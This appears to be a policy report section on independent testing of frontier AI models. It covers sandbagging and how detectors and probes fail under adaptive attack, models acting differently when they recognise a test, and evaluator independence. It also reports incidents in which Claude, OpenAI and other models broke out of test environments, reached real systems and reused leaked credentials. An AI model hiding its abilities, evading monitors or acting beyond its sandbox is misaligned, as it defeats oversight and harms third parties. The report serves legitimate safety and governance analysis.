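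*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared ways of recovering hidden abilities and found that some abilities could be recovered only by fine-tuning, according to a summary in Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues' *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026). A tester with black-box access would have missed those abilities.

In the most realistic exercise so far, the UK AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave a team of testers five models, two of which hid some of their ability. At first, the testers had 160 person-hours and could use outputs, prompts and activations, but not fine-tuning. They classified only one model correctly. They judged all three honest models suspicious and were confident that one of the two models hiding ability was the only one fit for deployment.

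One of the honest models was a copy of a small public model, padded to look larger. The testers expected more from a model of its apparent size and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. They put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95 per cent, although the exercise rewarded confident answers. A regulator that predicted a model's score from its size or training compute could wrongly suspect an honest developer in the same way.

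The testers then had another 80 person-hours with permission to fine-tune. Training a model on a single correct example let them catch the sandbagger they had missed and clear one honest model. But they wrongly cleared the other sandbagger, which they had caught earlier, and finished with correct verdicts on two of the five models. They had run out of time to fine-tune that sandbagger on the one test where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, and its score rose by about 35 points.

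Fine-tuning restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 points on a science test. In noughts and crosses, most models scored close to 100 per cent after seeing one winning game, because the opponent always played the same moves and the model only had to copy the winner's. The gain can also exceed what a model was hiding. One model gained 35 points but had been holding back only 13.

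These false alarms are a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a developer cheated, but they matter less for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If one example is enough to unlock a dangerous ability, an attacker who can fine-tune the model could unlock it too, whether or not anyone hid it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any underperformance before a test, without first proving that it exists.

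Noise injection did much worse in AISI's exercise than in the original experiments. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was hiding ability and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't, so a tester who measured 1.06 would learn almost nothing. Probes correctly flagged one of the two sandbagging models. But they also reacted to harmless behavior in other models, and the testers didn't trust them enough to act on the warning.

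Soopal and colleagues showed in November 2026 how quickly a detector can become nearly useless. They built models that underperformed on school maths problems, then tried to detect them with a program that compared answers given under different conditions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the program scored 0.978. After the researchers adapted the model twice to avoid detection, the program scored 0.560, although the model was still underperforming. The adaptation worked in seven of eight repeat runs, and each round of training took less than four minutes.

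In those experiments, probes flagged 99 per cent of the examples from honest models that had been fine-tuned, so they were detecting fine-tuning instead of sandbagging. Every commercial model has been fine-tuned in some way, so a probe like this could flag them all as sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also notes that probes vary in performance between models and generalise poorly between types of deception.

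Fine-tuning can also fail. When Soopal and colleagues trained one of their models on 50 correct solutions, its score in the condition where it underperformed fell from 4 to 1 per cent. In an earlier, very small test, fine-tuning recovered 20 points, but only when the training examples matched that condition. An outside tester would have to guess the condition.

All of these experiments used models that researchers had altered or prompted, and Soopal and colleagues' main results come from a model with only 3 billion parameters. AISI's two sandbaggers both came from one base model. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that underperforms on its own might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about what to do, or harder, if it resisted the training. The results still support letting testers fine-tune, because fine-tuning recovered far more ability than any other method in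 AISI's exercise.

### When a model knows it is being tested

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box testing is becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results won't show how it behaves with customers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote the piece with AVERI, an AI auditing institute.

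A model's written reasoning reveals only some of its suspicions that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 0.8 per cent of cases, but probes of its activations found signs of this awareness in 6.5 per cent. A later Anthropic method found such signs 16 per cent of the time in a model that never mentioned being tested. These figures depend on the accuracy of the probes, which can give false positives.

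Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo, working with OpenAI, edited the o3 model's reasoning as it worked. When the researchers removed passages that described the task as a possible test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Ordinary users can't edit a model's reasoning, so an outside tester would need deeper access to repeat this experiment.

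Apollo wants outside testers to have at least the raw reasoning traces, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and the model's activations. If the developer can suppress the model's awareness of tests, outside testers should be able to do so too. More generally, outside testers should get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outside testers don't need it.

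This equal-access rule is attractive because a regulator wouldn't have to list every technique in advance. But near a threshold, a developer that never fine-tunes its model internally would not have to let outsiders fine-tune it either, so the rule needs a fixed minimum like Apollo's.

Apollo's evidence is about how models behave, not what they can do. A model that recognises a test and behaves well has not necessarily scored lower on a hacking task. Apollo's case for access to activations is therefore weaker for capability thresholds than for tests of deception, though a model that can hide bad behaviour could presumably hide a skill in the same way. Apollo also earns money from such evaluations and would benefit from wider access.

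### Theft, trade secrets and delay

Developers' strongest objection to deep access is that somebody could steal the model or learn how they built it. Charnock and colleagues accept that the risk grows with each level of access. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from token probabilities alone, and someone with access to activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. A tester could also misuse a helpful-only version, for example to plan a cyberattack.

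The usual reply is that testers can use a model's internals without holding a copy of it. Under structured access, they send requests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The interface could accept a file of training examples, fine-tune the model and return only the model's answers. For more sensitive work, testers could use the developer's computers at its offices under supervision. Developers can also give testers temporary accounts, limit each person to the data they need and log everything they do.

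These measures protect against stolen weights better than they protect trade secrets. A tester who works for several AI companies can't forget what they learned at one when they visit the next. A confidentiality agreement lets a company sue over a leak, but the company would have trouble proving where a rival got a general idea about training. Testers can reduce this risk by asking for less information. They need to fine-tune a model to measure its hacking ability, but rarely need to know how the developer selected its training data.

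Secure enclaves could protect both sides. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer in which a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read or change it. The developer could supply the model and the testers could supply their questions, and neither would see the other's input. This would also stop a developer from training its model on the test. But Charnock and colleagues think that enclaves must become more efficient and easier to operate before testers can rely on them at scale. At present, everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

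Outside testing also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and watch for leaks. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail each time, and one staff member to coordinate each test. They add that companies already volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits may outweigh the burden. This is weak support for deeper access, because a company that volunteers also chooses how much access to give.

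Delay could cost more. Holding back a launch for 20 working days would cost the developer in the earlier worked example about €230 million in profit. But much of the outside testing can run alongside the developer's own, so it need not add 20 days to the schedule. Deeper access also saves some time, because testers who can see token probabilities need fewer runs.

Very short tests also make an understatement harder to catch. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, according to Charnock and colleagues. In the first phase of AISI's exercise, a team of three or four people did roughly a week's work and got four of five models wrong. A short deadline limits what testers can do even with good access. AISI's team was allowed to fine-tune the second sandbagger on the relevant test but didn't have time to do it.

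### Is the tested model the one on sale?

The longer a test takes, the more likely the model is to change before its release. The simplest way to check for changes is to compare hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one of a model's weights would almost certainly produce a different code. The tester hashes the model under test, and after the release someone hashes the model that serves customers. If the two hashes match, the weights are the same.

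If the developer's staff supply both codes, a match adds little to the company's word, so the tester or another independent party would need to run the program on the developer's servers. Some enclaves can issue a signed statement of which files they have loaded, which would reduce the need for trust. Zero-knowledge proofs could go further by letting a developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, but they are not yet practical for very large computations.

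A hash can also fail to match for harmless reasons. Developers often serve a compressed copy of a model, which has different weights from the original. And the hash covers only the weights, so it wouldn't change if the developer gave the model better tools or let it reason for longer. Testers therefore need a record of the deployment settings too.

A developer could supply a helpful-only version made from an earlier, weaker snapshot of the model. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal this, because refusal training changes a model's weights, so a helpful-only version never has the same hash as the product. The tester can avoid the problem by starting with the weights that customers will use and fine-tuning them to remove the refusals. This is another reason to include fine-tuning in the minimum access, even for a tester who doesn't suspect the developer of hiding anything.

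Testers can also record the model's answers to a set of prompts during the test, then send the same prompts to the public product after release and compare the answers. If the tested and public versions differ noticeably on 1 per cent of prompts, a tester needs about 300 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one difference. In practice the tester needs more, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Access to token probabilities would make the comparison much more sensitive.

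Retesting the public product needs no new technology and resembles the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. It would reveal a general upgrade fairly easily. A version that had improved only at hacking would be harder to notice, because the product's safeguards would block many of the prompts that could show the difference. For subjects like hacking, the tester has to run the deployed weights with the filters off.

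### Are the compute records complete?

Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for testing dangerous capabilities, so none of them includes compute logs. At AL3, a tester would see how much of the training data another model had generated, but not how much computation that took. To detect divided training, somebody has to examine the company's records.

An inspector can check the size of a recorded training run by calculating it twice, first as six times the model's parameters times its training tokens (the 6PD formula), then as the number of chips times their running time and the average speed they achieved. If the two results differ widely, one of the records is wrong. The inspector could also check the parameter count with the technique that worries developers, estimating a model's size from its token probabilities.

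It is harder to show that no run is missing. An accurate record of four training runs doesn't prove there wasn't a fifth. The inspector has to start from the chips and account for all of their time, as an accountant might start from a company's bank statements instead of its invoices.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training. Together they perform about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day and would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 in about two weeks. That is 4 per cent of a year, so a tester would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the chips' time from the records to rule out one hidden run of that size. Breakdowns and idle periods could easily take up more than 4 per cent. Data on electricity use would help the tester check whether chips were idle, because a chip in training draws far more power than an idle one.

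Chips missing from the records would defeat this check. Purchase records and cloud bills might expose them, but a developer could also train through another company. Lineage records can show which teacher model generated a student model's training data, but here too the inspector depends on the developer, which must have recorded the samples it threw away. Proofs that a training run used particular data and a particular amount of compute are still a research topic, so for now inspectors rely on ordinary documents, interviews and penalties for false statements.

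### The smallest package that covers every route

A tester, or a tester and an inspector working together, could cover every row of the table at the start of this section with the following:

- the weights that customers will use, with the filters off, reasoning traces visible and fine-tuning allowed through the developer's interface
- the last fully assessed version, under the same conditions
- the developer's scaffold and a free choice of token budget and attempts, for at least 20 working days
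- full reports and transcripts of the developer's own tests
- compute logs, records of generated data and the model's lineage, with enough purchase and usage records to check them
- a hash that the tester calculates, the deployment settings and a short retest after release.

The package is AL2 plus the internal test reports from AL3 and some records and retests that the access levels don't cover. It doesn't include activations, which Apollo would add. Probes of activations have so far raised too many false alarms to settle whether a model is above a threshold, and sharing activations adds to the risk of theft. That risk would be worth taking if fine-tuning produced an unexplained jump in the score, or if the reasoning traces included reasoning about the consequences of scoring well. Testers could then examine the activations at the developer's offices.

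Even this package would miss some understatements. Fine-tuning might not bring out a skill that appears only under conditions the tester never tries. It is also hard to use on open-ended work such as research, where nobody can supply a reference answer to train on. A developer could keep its strongest model out of testing by not disclosing it or by training it on unrecorded chips. Even with complete access, a tester can still report a low score because nobody has yet found the prompt or tool that would raise it.

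## Who tests models now, and how independent are they?

In almost every current arrangement, the developer chooses its outside testers, decides what they can see and can decline to invite them back. The main exception is the European Commission, which has the legal power to demand access to a model. The private evaluators with the best terms can publish without the developer's approval, but they still have to accept redactions.

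### What the EU requires

Appendix 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice requires a provider to have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. A provider is exempt if its model is one of the "similarly safe or safer" models described earlier, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. In the second case, the provider must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

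The second exemption is sensible while qualified testers are scarce, but the provider sets many of the terms that would attract them. A call that offers low pay, a short deadline and a strict confidentiality agreement may get no replies. The AI Office would have to examine the terms to know whether the search was serious.

Earlier proposals would have given the provider less choice. The Decoder reported that the first draft of the Code named the AI Office as a possible tester. *Position Statement*, from the European think tank interface, recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search for an evaluator failed. It also recommended that the AI Office accredit evaluators. The final Code includes a search provision close to the four-week one, but its appendices contain no accreditation scheme.

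The provider must give external evaluators the same resources as its own testing teams, including, as a guideline, at least 20 business days for testing. Under Appendix 3.4, these resources include "adequate" access to the model and information about past test results. Under Appendix 3.5, the provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the questions.

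The Code, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, requires external evaluators to have expertise in the risk, keep their information systems secure and be bound to protect commercial secrets. Neither appendix stops the provider from choosing and paying these evaluators.

External testers have often had fewer than 20 days. Apollo Research and AISI reportedly had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, although Anthropic had signed the Code by then. This did not necessarily breach the Code, which gives 20 days only as an example. The Commission also could not yet impose fines.

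Since August 2026, the Commission has had stronger powers than any evaluator hired under the Code. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

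The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access or giving misleading answers, up to the same maximum as for breaking its other duties. Negligence can be enough, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a wrong answer was deliberate.

How useful these powers are depends on the people who exercise them. When the Code appeared in 2025, the experts who chaired its drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and hiring technical specialists much faster. Without such specialists, the office could obtain a model and still fail to elicit its full capabilities.

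### What US law requires

None of the three state laws gives outsiders the right to measure a model. A summer 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed that clause before passing the bill.

Illinois' SB 315 requires a yearly audit. If a developer commits in its framework to ten attempts at each hacking task but allows the model only one, the auditor should notice. If the developer commits only to "appropriate" testing, a single attempt might pass the audit. The value of the audit therefore depends on how specific the developer made its own framework.

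SB 813 was one of two Californian bills from 2025 that tried to create a profession of AI auditors. As introduced, it would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. This would have given developers a reason to seek outside review, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The Attorney General could have withdrawn approval from a body that lost its independence, but probably only after someone had noticed a problem.

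AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have published a list of them and accepted reports of misconduct. Enrolment would have helped developers find auditors and the public identify bad ones, but it would not have changed who hires them.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the bill would create a market for independent verification, which would attract engineers, auditors and insurers. Most of the relevant experts now work for the companies that build the models.

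### Government institutes and the White House accord

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release under voluntary agreements. Their governments fund them, so neither depends on developers for income. But neither can make a developer hand over a model, and the developer decides what to do about the results. Anthropic says the two institutes have materially improved the security of its systems and has encouraged other developers to work with them.

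When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies who had tested their models before release, OpenAI named both institutes as well as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another company said it preferred not to identify its evaluators, so outsiders cannot judge how independent they are.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is one page long and, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore meet the pledge by hiring a sympathetic consultancy for a one-week review.

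### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave METR this access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise the redactions publicly but can't reveal the redacted text.

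This is a large change from METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic. In 2025, METR worked from an unredacted risk report, a draft internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a report published in February 2026, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR was mostly checking Anthropic's reasoning, using evidence Anthropic supplied. Evaluators who can search internal systems are more likely to find a high test score that a report left out.

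METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture protects valuable secrets, but it could prevent a check on training compute, because the 6PD formula for estimating it requires the number of parameters.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier system Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It therefore needs permission to publish on a subject where Anthropic made one of its most questionable decisions, the one on Mythos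 5 and the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developer.
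- METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire is analysing the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

All four projects are about whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None is designed to establish whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, should come closer to doing that, because OpenAI intends to explain how test results affect its release decisions.

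Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI's control over which employees the evaluators may interview. Mowshowitz welcomed the projects and the choice of evaluators, but argued that the evaluators get much less access than employees have. They can't read the company's internal chat, for instance, and nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

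The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Access owed | Who controls publication | Who acts on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Provider | Usually the provider | "Adequate"; 20 business days as a guide | Depends on the contract | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | Commission | What the Commission demands, including source code | Commission, within confidentiality rules | Commission, which can order withdrawal |
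| UK and US institutes | Developer and institute agree | Government | None by law | Depends on the agreement | Developer |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developer | Usually the developer | No right to test the model | Mainly the developer | Developer, under its own framework |
| White House accord | Developer | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Developer |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR agree | METR's donors | Close to an employee's | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic |
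| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI and Apollo agree | OpenAI offers to pay its assessors | Agreed project, four months | Apollo, subject to redactions | OpenAI |

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but a bank can't remove its inspectors. They work for an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish what it finds.

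### The evaluator's own conflict of interest

An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and never makes the payment depend on the result. This rules out paying for favorable results, but an evaluator that embarrasses OpenAI could still lose the next contract.

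Some evaluators refuse payment from developers. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it takes none for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it access and free tokens. It can afford this because of its donors, and in August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A smaller organisation may have to choose between taking developers' money and closing.

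Evaluators that refuse payment still depend on developers for access, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach showed. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three trips. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

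That admission is the best evidence that evaluators feel this pressure. OpenAI was not paying either organisation for a favourable verdict, and both have reputations for independence. A commercial tester with a dozen employees and one large client would presumably feel more pressure.

Contracts give developers more direct control. In the excerpts that OpenAI published, assessors must submit their work for written approval before publishing it. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and the outputs of any model version that the public can't use.

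The definition matters near a threshold. Once OpenAI releases a model, results from the public version are no longer confidential on this ground. But OpenAI normally doesn't release the helpful-only version, so a tester that got a much higher score from that version than OpenAI had reported would need OpenAI's permission to publish it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved several critical reports, so it may well agree, but the tester can't be sure it will.

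The newer agreements give evaluators more freedom to publish. OpenAI told Reuters that it doesn't seek approval over the full text of evaluators' reports and that evaluators can disclose major redactions. Apollo's agreement doesn't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule restricts some of the most useful evidence, because staff testimony is often the only way to learn whether a low score was deliberate.

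An evaluator's other business ties to a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Anthropic announced the group in 2025, along with a joint product to help large companies adopt its coding tool. Accenture would therefore lose sales if customers stopped trusting Claude. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter whose conditions for embedded evaluators include having no other significant business with the companies they assess.

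### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested what happens when inspected firms can no longer choose and pay their inspectors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required plants with high pollution potential to be audited yearly by a private firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to be qualified, and a plant couldn't keep the same one for more than three years in a row.

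The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants, of which the researchers randomly moved 233 to a new system with three main changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These visits were called back-checks.

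In the second year, the fund also paid auditors more if their readings were close to the back-check readings. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Reports under the old system were largely false. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), when the true figure was 59 per cent. The false readings clustered just below the limit, much like the headcounts of 49 that French firms declared.

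Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it didn't. Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from changing auditors' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015.

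### What would carry over to AI?

Gujarat's old audit system failed even though it had qualified auditors and compulsory rotation, which is a warning for AI policy. The Code's list of qualifications and AB 1405's register would make testers more competent and easier to trace, but Gujarat's experience suggests that competent auditors will still report what their clients want if the clients choose and pay them.

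Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge developers a levy and pay the testers itself. Ten testers working for 20 days at €1,000 a day each would cost €200,000 before computing, which is about 0.001 per cent of the yearly turnover of the developer in the earlier worked example. The levy could also fund testers between releases, which would reduce their dependence on any one developer.

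Random assignment is harder with so few qualified organisations. If five could test a model's hacking skills and two of them had business ties to the developer, the regulator could choose from only three. Random assignment would still help, because a tester's next assignment would no longer depend on pleasing the developer. But developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, three developers with their own teams could occupy most of the available testers.

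Back-checks have an advantage in AI because a stored model, unlike a factory's smoke, doesn't change between visits. But no instrument can measure a model's true capability the way a good one can measure a chimney's emissions. Two testers might agree on a low score because both missed the same technique, so paying them for agreement, as Gujarat did, could reward shared mistakes.

A better bonus for AI testing would go to a tester who gets a valid score higher than the previous one. That would encourage strong elicitation, which developers have an incentive to avoid near a threshold. It could also encourage exaggeration, so the tester would have to supply transcripts others could check and a method they could repeat.

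The drop in pollution from plants in Gujarat is the finding least certain to carry over to AI testing. The regulator there could order plants to close, and honest reports made this threat more credible. An honest high score could also have legal consequences under the EU's AI Act. In California, such a score would trigger only the measures the developer had promised in its own framework.

### False statements, whistleblowers and random retests

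Penalties for false statements do little about light testing, because an accurate report of a weak test isn't false. Lawmakers could instead require, for example, a named executive to certify that the company knows of no higher score by any method, and that it tested the model with at least the tools and token budget of its own products. Light testing would make that certification false. US law has required a similar certification for company accounts since 2002, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI executive would have a strong reason to question the testing team closely before signing.

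Whistleblowers can supply evidence of intent that tests cannot. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who overheard a conversation about lowering a score might not qualify. It also does not protect reports made to outside evaluators.

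OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, evaluators working inside a company will learn less if its staff fear losing their jobs for answering frankly. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

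EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, a few months after the Code's chairs had asked for one. A whistleblower can also report that a test was never run, for example because managers cancelled it after a high preliminary result.

Random retests would work differently in AI than in Gujarat. If the leading developers together released 18 models a year and each retest took 20 working days, one team would need 360 working days to retest them all. Two teams in each field could therefore retest every model within the year, with time to spare. The limit would be how many separate tests a team could repeat on each model.

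A regulator could deal with this by waiting for the developer's results and then choosing at random which tests to repeat. Suppose a developer reports 100 tests and has run 20 of them with too little effort. If the regulator repeats ten chosen at random, it has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20. If the developer knew in advance which ten the regulator would repeat, it could run those properly and neglect the rest.

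### The case against mandatory outside testing

While the EU was drafting its Code, technology companies argued that compulsory outside testing went beyond the AI Act. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, objected to the "burdensome" external assessments in the third draft. Meta later refused to sign the Code, arguing that it exceeded the Act's scope.

The legal argument has some merit. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't specify who should do it, and a recital refers to "internal or independent external testing". But the Code is voluntary, so a provider that objects to outside evaluators can try to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another way.

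Critics also say the science of testing is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents. A law could therefore force developers to pay for results that nobody can interpret, and the public might take an outside tester's certificate as proof of safety.

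The scientific limits of testing are a good reason not to treat an outside test as a guarantee, but a weaker reason to rely on the developer alone, because the developer's tests have the same limits and already determine which safeguards apply. An outside tester can show that a reported score was too low without predicting how the model will behave in the world.

More testers also mean more places from which somebody could steal or misuse a model. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The Code requires evaluators to have suitable security, which excludes careless organisations but also reduces the already small number of candidates.

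The strongest objection comes from tests in 2026 that affected real systems. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations, found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all the evaluations the same day. In three incidents, the earliest in April, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The tests ran in an outside company's environment, which was supposed to be sealed but had been connected to the internet by mistake.

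OpenAI's models were involved in similar incidents. In one test by the security company Irregular, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real website, found login details there and used them, according to OpenAI (2026).

In a test that began on 25 July, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Some then acted outside the simulated network. AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with outside services and reused an access key that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

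A law that required more tests of this kind could cause more accidents, which would harm people who never agreed to take part. Stopping outside tests would not remove the danger, because a developer that wants to know whether its model can hack still has to test it. The Hugging Face breach happened during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Safer test environments would help with both outside tests and developers' own.

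Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had resumed external cyber evaluations by 31 August, under new conditions for anyone testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should normally cut off internet access, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor it continuously. If the model goes outside the permitted area, the monitor should end the run. Before the evaluation, testers should also look for weak points in the test environment by having the model try to break out under close human supervision.

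These safety conditions are reasonable, but they could lower a model's score. A real attacker can download tools from the internet, and a model that can't may fail a task it would otherwise complete. Testers can limit this problem by copying useful tools into the sealed environment. A run that the monitor stops early also looks like a failure unless the tester records it separately. Testers can report how many runs the monitor ended and how far the model had got in each. Otherwise, a model could score below a threshold that its actual capabilities exceed.
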